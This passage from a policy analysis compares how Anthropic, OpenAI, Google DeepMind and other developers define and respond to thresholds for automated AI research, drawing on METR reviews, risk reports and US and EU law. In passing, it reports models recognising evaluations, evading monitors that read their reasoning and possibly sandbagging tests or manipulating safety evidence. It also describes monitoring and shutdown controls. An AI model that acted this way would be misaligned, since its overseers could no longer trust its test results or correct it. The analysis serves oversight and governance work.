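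The second condition sets a higher bar than a comparison with the average. Suppose Anthropic's models gained 10 points a year on some index before AI helped much, but 12 a year during the best three generations. They would then have to gain 24 points a year to meet the condition. A rate of 19 would be 1.9 times the old average but only about 1.6 times the best stretch. The difference could matter because METR compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. Brinsa reports that Anthropic may have had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which would make the later rise look larger. Anthropic also launched its coding agent in February 2025, so some of METR's baseline may already include significant help from AI.

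Version 3.0 at least specified 2018 to 2024 as its baseline. The current version gives no baseline dates and leaves the company to decide when AI's contribution became significant and how fast progress would have been without it.

The third condition is easy to meet because it requires only a plausible case that AI contributed substantially to the doubling. AI doesn't have to be the only cause, or even certainly the main one, so the company can't avoid the threshold just by showing that it also hired more people.

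The fourth condition has the opposite effect. A company whose pace has doubled can argue that the next doubling is unlikely because chips or data are about to run short, and the only way to check that argument is to wait. The condition makes some sense if the goal is early warning of an intelligence explosion, since a single burst of progress isn't an explosion, but it is irrelevant if the goal is for developers to refuse a closed loop.

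### What happens after Anthropic crosses it

The policy lists separate responses to the threshold for Anthropic and for the whole industry. Anthropic plans ambitious research on security against the world's best-resourced attackers. It also plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI systems search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. In addition, it plans systematic tests of Claude's behaviour and an in-house team that finds more ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its public bug bounty programmes combined.

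These plans are useful, but crossing the threshold doesn't trigger them. Anthropic describes the column as an overview of commitments it makes elsewhere, and it had already launched the security projects by April 2026. Many of the details are in a separate roadmap of public goals, which Anthropic says are "not hard commitments".

The industry column is much stricter. In it, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the developer's products or stealing its model weights. The argument must also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive, and the chance that training has given the models dangerous goals. Anthropic warns that by this stage AI systems may have done much of the research behind the argument and could have manipulated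 the evidence. Although these recommendations apply to Anthropic too, the company writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

If Anthropic crosses the threshold and its next risk report is significantly redacted, the company must obtain outside review, with at least one reviewer seeing each section nearly unredacted. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months to explain what its models could do and why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. A report counts as significantly redacted if a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether to agree with it. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body alongside the company's board, must approve the choice of reviewers.

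Anthropic can act before the reviewers finish. Its chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the report and any plans that depend on it. They then send the report to the board and the Trust. Reviewers receive it within a week after that, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The policy mentions that the review could be finished before the board and the Trust see the report, but doesn't yet require this.

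Only Appendix A of the policy can oblige Anthropic to delay anything. It applies to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those it has concluded cross the AI research threshold. The obligation also depends on what competitors are doing.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
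| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can show it has contained the risk | To match or exceed those competitors' precautions | Yes, until it does |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| A competitor has such a model, or soon will, and can't show that it has contained the risk | Nothing specific | No |

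The appendix doesn't cover the situation in the last row, which may be the most likely one. If OpenAI or Google, which also build frontier models, were close behind and had a poor safety case, neither of the first two rows would apply, and Anthropic could carry on. The same is true if Anthropic couldn't tell how its rivals were doing. Anthropic expects this to happen often and says it would then have to use its best judgment.

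A further safeguard for this case is that the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the risk report if Anthropic thinks the risk from the whole industry is high and its reason for going ahead rests largely on other companies' models being dangerous anyway. This involves more people in the decision but sets no criteria for when they should refuse.

The policy also requires risk reports to cover any internal model that Anthropic is using for "large-scale, fully autonomous research", whether or not the company has crossed the threshold. If Anthropic determines that such a model poses significantly greater risks than any it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. This requirement comes closer to describing a closed loop than anything in the threshold itself, but it only obliges Anthropic to report the research, and the policy doesn't define "large-scale".

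### What the February revision removed

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy promised that the company would not train or deploy a model that crossed a threshold unless adequate safeguards were in place. If a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, the company would have had to identify the most pressing risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. These promises applied regardless of what competitors did.

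Version 3.0 withdrew them. Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore separated what it expects to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

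Anthropic also gives a more practical reason for the change. Earlier versions of the policy listed the specific controls that each level of danger would require, and Anthropic came to find these lists too rigid because nobody could know years ahead which tests or safeguards would work. The new policy instead calls for a strong argument that a system is safe. This is reasonable, and several of the difficulties with test scores and fixed limits in earlier sections support it. The rigidity of the lists is a reason to replace them, but only the worry about competitors supports dropping the promise to wait until the argument is good enough.

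In return, Anthropic mainly added risk reports and provisions for outside review. It clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, as every company is, and the current version adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer.

### The February and August reports

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), the first of the new reports, rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined that survey closely.

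The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Employees would have chosen it whether they put the chance at 45% or at zero, so sixteen people who all thought it was 45% would have produced a unanimous result that looked reassuring.

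Five of the 16 staff surveyed gave a less sceptical answer at first, and Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they had meant. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and that the company had counted the missing answer as a no. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but following up only on the worrying answers can shift a survey's result in only one direction. Staff could also tell from the survey's title and wording that the company would use it to decide whether the model had reached the next level.

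METR's most important criticism is that showing AI can't replace a junior researcher doesn't show that it can't dramatically speed up research. This would apply even to a perfect survey. AI systems might write all the code, run every experiment and analyse the results while people still chose the overall direction. Progress could then be far faster without anyone losing their job. The survey could help rule out full replacement, but it barely addressed whether AI could dramatically speed up research, which is the other half of the threshold.

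METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests supported that conclusion, and by the time it published in May, the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it was automating a scientific field. That record of public use was good evidence, but it didn't exist in February, when Anthropic had to decide, and a company applying a threshold to a new model will never have one.

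A pledge should also avoid a weakness of this first review, Anthropic's power to veto publication. Anthropic didn't use the veto and redacted nothing, but METR said it wanted future agreements to let Anthropic redact but not veto. For the autumn reviews, METR described a right to redact non-public information, and METR was free to disclose when Anthropic had used it.

The second report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, kept the risk from automated research at "low". According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it did so with noticeably less confidence, because models had by then reached the top of the company's best task-based tests. Anthropic also decided not to release an internal model, called Model 2, that appeared more powerful than its best public one, though keeping a model from customers doesn't prevent employees from using it to build the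 next one. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was not slowing development more broadly.

In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that figure more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

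Both versions fit the same evidence, and the public sentence wasn't false. But the threshold in Anthropic's policy was 2, and 1.97 is only 1.5% below it, a difference far too small for any of the measurements to resolve. Readers would have concluded from the public report that the company was below its threshold, but from the private one that nobody could tell.

### Has Anthropic crossed it?

METR published its review of the August report on 5 November. It agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. A company can cross its threshold while catastrophic risk is low because the threshold concerns how fast AI is improving, whereas the danger at any moment depends on what the current models can do and how well the company controls them.

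In the same week, according to Cotra, Anthropic wrote in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. An S-1 is the document a US company files before it first sells shares to the public. Companies word these documents defensively because shareholders can sue over omitted risks, so "may" could mean anything from a remote chance to a near certainty.

The sentence is still hard to reconcile with the policy, because the first condition is met as soon as the company expects a doubling. Anthropic must therefore have thought a doubling soon was possible but not probable, or have had doubts about one of the other conditions. Cotra's account of the filing doesn't show which.

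Cotra went further and concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold already. Under the policy, the pace must have doubled and AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Cotra's conclusion can therefore stand even though, on METR's central estimate, AI alone had not quite doubled the pace.

Cotra's conclusion is less well supported on the baseline, because METR compared the recent pace with an earlier average, while the policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained stretch. The range of METR's estimate includes values that would fall short even against the earlier average, which is the easier comparison. The fourth condition is also unresolved, because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of what might hold back further acceleration, and Cotra had not seen it.

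The public evidence supports METR's judgment that a crossing is "plausible" better than it supports a definite yes or no. The consequences of that judgment depend on the burden of proof, which was stricter for Anthropic in an older version of its policy. Version 2.0 required the company to make an affirmative case that its models were sufficiently far from each threshold, so an outside reviewer who found a crossing plausible would have shown that this case had failed. The current policy applies if "we determine" that the threshold has been met, so the same finding does not oblige Anthropic to act.

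The company's estimates have also varied. Mowshowitz notes that the system card Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. That is consistent with the August figure of just under 2 and with METR's 1.9 in November. It is also consistent with Anthropic having crossed its threshold in the summer, or not crossing it until the following year.

### The 14-day wait

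Anthropic has since restricted its own use of AI in research, without invoking the threshold. In September, its chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must improve capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed on 30 November with proposals for legislation and a list of voluntary steps.

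The most relevant step is a 14-day waiting period after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and "a first small step towards a speed limit to prevent full RSI". The wait could grow longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

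The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the September proposal to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In his scathing *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure. Even on his optimistic assumption that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the dangerous point, six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks.

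The wait is better drafted than the threshold, though. It specifies what the company will not do, which models this applies to and how long it lasts. Nobody has to estimate the pace of progress or find out what OpenAI is doing, and an auditor could check most of the company's compliance using records of who used which model.

The two-week wait still has gaps. It starts when training ends, so it doesn't clearly cover a version of the model that engineers saved a week earlier. Safety research is exempt, but the same agents and methods can often be used for capabilities research too. Older models can keep working on capabilities during the wait. On the fifteenth day, the company can put the new model to work without having to review what it learned during the wait or decide whether to proceed.

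### The threshold as a boundary for a refusal

Some of Anthropic's wording is worth copying. The company distinguishes faster researchers from faster progress, which many public statements on self-improvement don't. Its threshold also counts expected as well as observed acceleration, so it can apply before harm occurs.

Those strengths suit a threshold meant to make people pay attention. A refusal also needs someone outside the company to say when it applies, and here Anthropic makes every important judgment: what counts as significant help from AI, how fast progress would otherwise have been, whether a doubling has occurred and whether more acceleration is likely. Its responsible scaling officer, co-founder Sam McCandlish, also decides what the policy means. An insider in that job may be scrupulous, and METR had unusually good access in 2026, but METR could only publish an opinion.

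The company can also change the threshold. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, whose agreement isn't required. Anthropic may publish the new text on the day it takes effect. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects any frontier developer that technically crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way to modify the threshold or otherwise ignore the event, and wants companies to honour their thresholds even then. Anthropic gave a coherent reason for its July revision, so the revision isn't proof of such a manoeuvre. But a pledge shouldn't leave people wondering about the timing of a change, and this one narrowed the threshold one week before the date by which METR thinks the company's models may already have crossed it.

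Suppose Anthropic announced tomorrow that it had crossed the threshold, and a competitor with weak safeguards was a few months behind. Anthropic would have to publish a risk report, with an outside review if the report was heavily redacted. The board and the Trust might have to approve. Meanwhile, the company could use its most capable research agents to start training a successor without breaking the policy. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside check on whether it has followed the policy, but that check covers procedures and not outcomes, so it would find nothing wrong.

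## The thresholds of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers

OpenAI still promises to halt development once a model can automate AI research, a promise Anthropic no longer makes. But OpenAI's promise takes effect only after an enormous acceleration in AI progress, and OpenAI decides when it applies and when it ends.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, now in its second version (15 April 2025), covers three categories: AI self-improvement, cybersecurity, and biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but in November it was still rating new models by the framework's two levels, High and Critical.

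A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold when its effect equals giving every researcher at the company a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with the same researchers in 2024.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold when it can fully automate AI research, as shown by either of two indicators. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a model that produces a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster time, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024.

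These levels are far apart. In the simple model used to analyse the pace of progress, better algorithms and more training compute each supply half of progress. If an assistant doubles what each researcher gets done, algorithms improve about 1.4 times as fast, but training compute grows no faster, so the overall pace rises by only about a fifth. The lagging indicator requires progress to be five times as fast. A doubling of the pace, like the one METR estimated at Anthropic, would fall in between, and OpenAI's framework would require nothing beyond what it already required at High.

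At High, the framework's entry for self-improvement requires only that OpenAI have security controls that meet its High standard. A High rating for cybersecurity also requires safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, before the company uses it widely in-house. The omission of these safeguards from the self-improvement entry is odd, because research agents do most of their work in-house.

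OpenAI promises to "halt further development" at the Critical threshold until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this lets development resume once OpenAI has written those specifications. A separate rule then requires the company to reduce the risk sufficiently while development continues. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the second version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

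OpenAI's framework covers significant agents that the company uses only internally, if they substantially advance what its models can do. OpenAI also treats the result of any one-off test as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because someone may later find a better way to use the model. Someone drafting a pledge could copy both rules.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The group may ask for independent opinions but doesn't have to. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Either way, a company can reorganise its own staff at any time, which is a reason for a pledge to name an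 outside judge.

### How OpenAI rated its 2026 models

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, rated all three models in that family below High for self-improvement. One of them was Sol, which OpenAI had used to help post-train Luna from a vague prompt. In September, OpenAI also rated GPT-6 Astra below High, based on five tests described in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

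The most realistic test used 41 bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, the equivalent of 32 bugs. Its score was higher than Sol's but below OpenAI's "indicative threshold", a score the company sets in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a level.

Another test gave Astra one chip and asked it to make a small language model train faster. The score is

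(t₀ − t)/t₀,

where t₀ is the original training time and t is the new one. The best human solution scored 72.38%, which means it trained the model about 3.6 times as fast. Astra beat Sol here too, but OpenAI cautions that the task is small and doesn't show that a model could design and run frontier-scale pre-training.

In a third test, the agent had five hours to post-train a small open model. OpenAI scored it as

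(S − S₀)/(S₁ − S₀),

where S is the result, S₀ is the untrained model's score and S₁ is the score of a version that already follows instructions. OpenAI caps the result at 1, so an agent that slightly beat the reference version would get the same mark as one that beat it by a wide margin. This makes sense for checking competence, but a capped test can't reveal how superhuman an agent is.

The remaining tests covered 72 machine-learning competitions and low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware. OpenAI adopted this set of tests with GPT-5.6, partly because models had little room left to improve on one older test and another contained problems that nobody could solve under the test conditions.

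All five tests measure performance on separate tasks, whereas the High level concerns a model's effect on every researcher in the company. Within a week of the card's publication, OpenAI said that its agents did three days' work for every day of work its researchers did, according to *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026). A human assistant who did that much good work would comfortably exceed the High level. The agents could still fall below it if much of their work is worth less than an engineer's. But then OpenAI would have to estimate how much less before it could apply its own definition, and it can't get that estimate from a score on 41 bugs.

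GPT-6.2 Astra reached OpenAI's High threshold in November, but GPT-6.2 Sol did not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as calling Astra the first such model it is "deploying externally", so an unreleased model may have reached the threshold earlier. Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for admitting that Astra reached it and acknowledges the company's extra monitoring and alignment checks, but doubts that they would be enough when they mattered most.

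The headings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) suggest that the company has no dedicated test for the Critical level of self-improvement, at which it promises to halt. The card has sections on Critical-level tests for both biology and cybersecurity. For self-improvement, it has one section on tests for the High level and another on "additional informational assessments".

Testing may also become less trustworthy. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising that it was being evaluated, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly in it. OpenAI's framework sensibly requires either finding a test that overcomes this problem or assuming a cautious upper bound on what the model could have scored.

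### The case against the Critical level

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the Critical level would come too late, that nobody could measure it and that OpenAI shouldn't be judging it.

Suppose "several months" in the lagging indicator means six, and progress jumps straight to five times the 2024 pace and stays there. By the time the condition is met, the company will have made progress that would have taken 6 × 5 = 30 months at the 2024 pace, which the post rounds up to about three years. At four weeks per generation, those six months would produce about six and a half new generations.

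These assumptions are generous to OpenAI, because a real acceleration would probably build up gradually. If the pace rose steadily from one to five over the year before the six months began, the company would make another three years of progress in that year. If the pace levelled off at four, the lagging indicator would never apply, even if the company made eight years' progress in two.

The leading indicator should give earlier warning, but the post dismisses it because it requires an agent that already does research better than the best people. That objection seems right, because a developer could automate most of its research with a very large number of merely good agents, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner's experiments on safety failures suggest.

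The framework doesn't define a generational improvement or a superhuman research scientist, and it doesn't specify how to compare one release with another or how many months count as "several". According to the post, even the best-measured trend is uncertain. Epoch AI's 95% confidence interval for its estimate of algorithmic progress in pre-training ran from 4.5 to 14.3 months, and much recent progress has come from post-training, which is harder to measure.

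An assessor with good access could probably distinguish a fivefold acceleration from no acceleration. METR's estimates for Anthropic all lay between 1.1 and 2.9, which is less than a threefold range, so the post goes too far when it suggests that a fivefold acceleration might already be within the measurement error. OpenAI made its threshold easier to detect by setting it high, but it is so high that detection would come too late to be much use.

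The post also compares OpenAI's factor of five unfavourably with Anthropic's factor of two. The numbers are comparable only as warnings, because OpenAI's framework calls for a halt when its threshold is crossed, while crossing Anthropic's doesn't in itself oblige the company to stop anything. A drafter would want a pledge that calls for a halt at Anthropic's factor of two.

The strongest complaint is about who judges. Outside organisations, including government institutes in the United States and Britain, tested GPT-5.5's biological and cyber capabilities, but none tested self-improvement. That had not changed by September. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra's hacking, but the self-improvement section of the model's card names no outside evaluator. In its framework, OpenAI promises third-party testing only if it thinks a deployment warrants such testing and suitable testers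 are available.

Finally, the post objects to what it calls an escape hatch, which lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model at High or Critical without comparable ones. The framework allows this only if OpenAI rigorously confirms what the other developer has done, publicly acknowledges the adjustment, judges that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remains more protective than the other developer.

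This clause is tighter than the equivalent part of Anthropic's policy, in which Anthropic promises nothing specific when a dangerous competitor is close behind. But if the competitor has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could be "more protective" with weak ones. The clause could also shorten a halt, which lasts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, because it lets OpenAI decide that less protection is adequate.

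As a replacement, the post proposes that developers halt when METR's 50% time horizon reaches two months, as judged by an independent body. Two months is the author's rough guess at how long a good researcher, working without AI, needs to write a paper that a leading conference accepts. In May the author hoped this threshold would leave about two years to prepare. By November, GPT-6 Astra had reached a time horizon of one working week, only about three doublings short of two months. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a model would reach the threshold in roughly 11 months.

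This rule has the advantage of relying on a number that OpenAI doesn't control. Its weaknesses are that time horizons are measured on tidy tasks and can be off by a factor of two. An independent body could still apply the rule far more easily than the present wording.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have answered the post. It has since made statements on the same subject, but without defending the threshold. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* said the company's goals included building an automated AI researcher and "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop". OpenAI has also said it will advocate for international approaches to deciding when and how development should slow or stop. That would be useful, but the company already has a unilateral rule about when to stop, and neither statement explains how it would apply that rule.

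### What OpenAI did about a possible Critical rating

OpenAI has not yet said that a model reached Critical for self-improvement. It has gone through the process for cybersecurity, where the framework also requires the company to halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, from tests over the previous few days.

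In the testing that followed, Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company built a new version of the benchmark from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. On 1 September, OpenAI rated the model Critical.

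OpenAI could have argued for a lower rating for Astra. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 realistic hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI also relied on its own expert-led tests, in which Astra broke into a hardened operating system within 12 hours. On this evidence, OpenAI is willing to declare that a model has crossed a threshold.

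A halt is harder to identify in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), which describes a slowdown with several parts. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained smaller models and tested its safeguards. It also paused many Astra workloads until engineers could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. Other Astra training continued because it already met the new requirements.

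On 3 September, two days after the Critical rating and 27 days after the first warning, OpenAI released Astra to the public.

This isn't clearly a breach. OpenAI wrote stricter security requirements during those weeks, and the framework allows development to resume once the company has specified what the Critical standard requires. The slowdown was also expensive, as OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity. But anyone who had read "halt further development" in 2025 would probably have expected more than a partial pause followed by a launch. The framework also said that OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, when Astra may already have reached that level, the company was still describing the update as a future step.

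If OpenAI treated a Critical rating for self-improvement in the same way, it might stop its riskiest projects, write new rules for the rest, and resume within weeks. That could be a reasonable response to a hacking tool, because the company can keep the tool away from attackers and the internet. It suits self-improvement less well, because the danger is that capabilities advance faster than oversight, and in OpenAI's own example a model at that level would produce its successor in four weeks.

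Some of the measures would still suit a pledge about research agents. If the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI also introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before internal use, followed by a period of restricted use. This resembles requiring approval before a successor model starts work, although the framework required it because of Astra's hacking ability, not its usefulness in research. A future model that was very good at research but mediocre at hacking might reach the High threshold for self-improvement without triggering any of these internal safeguards.

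OpenAI went further on 18 November, when it published separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training now runs without an internet connection and stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also stop a model's output in research jobs within 35 seconds of an instruction. A company with this ability can halt work quickly, so the remaining difficulty is deciding to do so.

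### Google DeepMind's two levels

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, has one level for accelerating machine-learning research and another for automating it. OpenAI combines the two under Critical.

A model reaches the acceleration level when its use has substantially sped up AI progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. This threshold is close to Anthropic's but simpler, because it uses fixed baseline years and doesn't require the acceleration to look likely to continue. It counts only acceleration that has already happened, so it can't apply as early as a threshold that includes forecasts. Google's published gains from AlphaEvolve, such as the 1% cut in Gemini's training time, were far less than a doubling.

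A model reaches the automation level when it can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers who are improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. "Any team" could mean at least one team or every team. A model that could replace a small group that tunes training settings would meet the first reading, but to meet the second it would also have to replace the people who decide what Gemini should become. A pledge that borrows this wording should specify which meaning it intends.

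In response, Google DeepMind recommends tighter security for model weights, with stricter protection at the automation level, and calls for a safety case before it releases the model. A safety case is a structured argument that the company has reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The 2025 version extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that reach the advanced research levels, which matters more for self-improvement than the rule on releases. Google's own governance bodies decide whether the safety case is good enough.

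In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither level. The company based this largely on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning problems, which measures something much narrower than the pace of progress across a company. The result is also more than a year old, and Gemini 4 has since replaced Gemini 3 Pro, so the result is poor evidence of what Google's systems can do now.

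### Other developers

Amazon's 2025 framework has the most direct wording. A model crosses its threshold for automated AI research if it could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks. Amazon promises not to deploy such a model without adequate safeguards. Like Anthropic's replacement criterion, this threshold does not cover a system that does nearly all of the work. The promise also does little to limit how Amazon uses the model internally.

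Microsoft covers the subject under "advanced autonomy", which its 2025 framework defines as the ability to complete expert-level tasks alone, including AI research and development. Microsoft also promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently mitigate. This promise is broader than Amazon's, though Microsoft decides what counts as sufficient mitigation.

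Meta's framework from the same year covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and xAI's covered misuse and loss of control. Neither had a threshold for automated AI research.

Among Chinese organisations, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has done the most work in this area. It published a risk framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025, and its researchers tested models for uncontrolled autonomous AI research. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which make some of the most capable Chinese models, had published no comparable threshold by the end of 2025.

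Any of these companies may have rewritten its policy since, as Anthropic did. Drafters should check for a later version before copying a clause, and should cite the date of the version they use.

### What the law requires

Neither the European Union nor California requires a threshold for AI research as such.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must define risk levels for each of four dangers, based mainly on what their models can do. One of these dangers is loss of control, and the code mentions AI that autonomously creates or improves AI systems as a possible cause. A signatory therefore has to consider self-improvement, but it decides where to set the levels and whether any of them concerns AI research.

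California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. It also requires them to address risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The law defines catastrophic risk to include a model escaping its developer's control and causing mass casualties or more than $1 billion of damage. Faster AI research doesn't count as a catastrophic risk unless it leads to harm of that kind.

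In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with both sets of rules. It covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, while the company's own approach to the most serious risks stays in the older framework. The new document says that the two may define catastrophic risk differently, and that only the legal one depends on how much computing went into a model.

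That dependence could leave a serious gap. California's definition of a frontier model starts at 10²⁶ operations. If most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, as Anthropic's Sam McCandlish wrote, some of the year's most capable models may fall outside the definition. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, so its rules probably cover more of them.

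California's law is still useful to someone drafting a pledge. A large developer must follow the framework it publishes and must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. It must publish any material change to the framework, with its reasons, within 30 days. If a company put its pledge in that framework rather than in a blog post, the state's attorney general could enforce it. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a frontier developer, and the company could still amend the pledge.

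### The frameworks compared

A developer could borrow a fixed baseline from Google DeepMind, an early threshold from Anthropic and a commitment to halt from OpenAI, but no framework combines all three. None of the frameworks lets an outsider decide whether the company has crossed its threshold.

| Framework and level | Quantity measured | Baseline | Who judges | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Ability to replace all its research staff, or a doubled pace of progress that seems likely to rise further | Staff costs for replacement. For pace, the rate expected without AI and the fastest sustained rate before significant help from AI | Anthropic | Outside review if the next risk report is heavily redacted. Delay only in some competitive situations |
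| OpenAI, High, April 2025 | Help equal to a capable mid-career research engineer for every researcher | The same researchers in 2024 | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal group | Stronger security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical, April 2025 | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation in a fifth of the time for several months | None for the agent. The pace of 2024 for the new generation | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal group | Halt until OpenAI has specified Critical-standard safeguards |
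| Google DeepMind, acceleration, September 2025 | Pace of AI progress, for example doubled | 2020 to 2024 | Google's governance bodies | Stronger security, and a safety case before release |
| Google DeepMind, automation, September 2025 | Ability to do all the work of "any" AI research team | The team's cost | Google's governance bodies | Stricter security, and a safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
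| Amazon, 2025 | Ability to replace researchers and automate frontier development | None stated | Amazon | No deployment without adequate safeguards |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Ability to complete expert-level tasks alone, including AI research | Human experts | Microsoft | Safeguards, or a pause if they are not sufficient |
| Meta and xAI, 2025 | No threshold for AI research | None | Not applicable | None specific to AI research |

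## Writing the pledge and checking that it is kept

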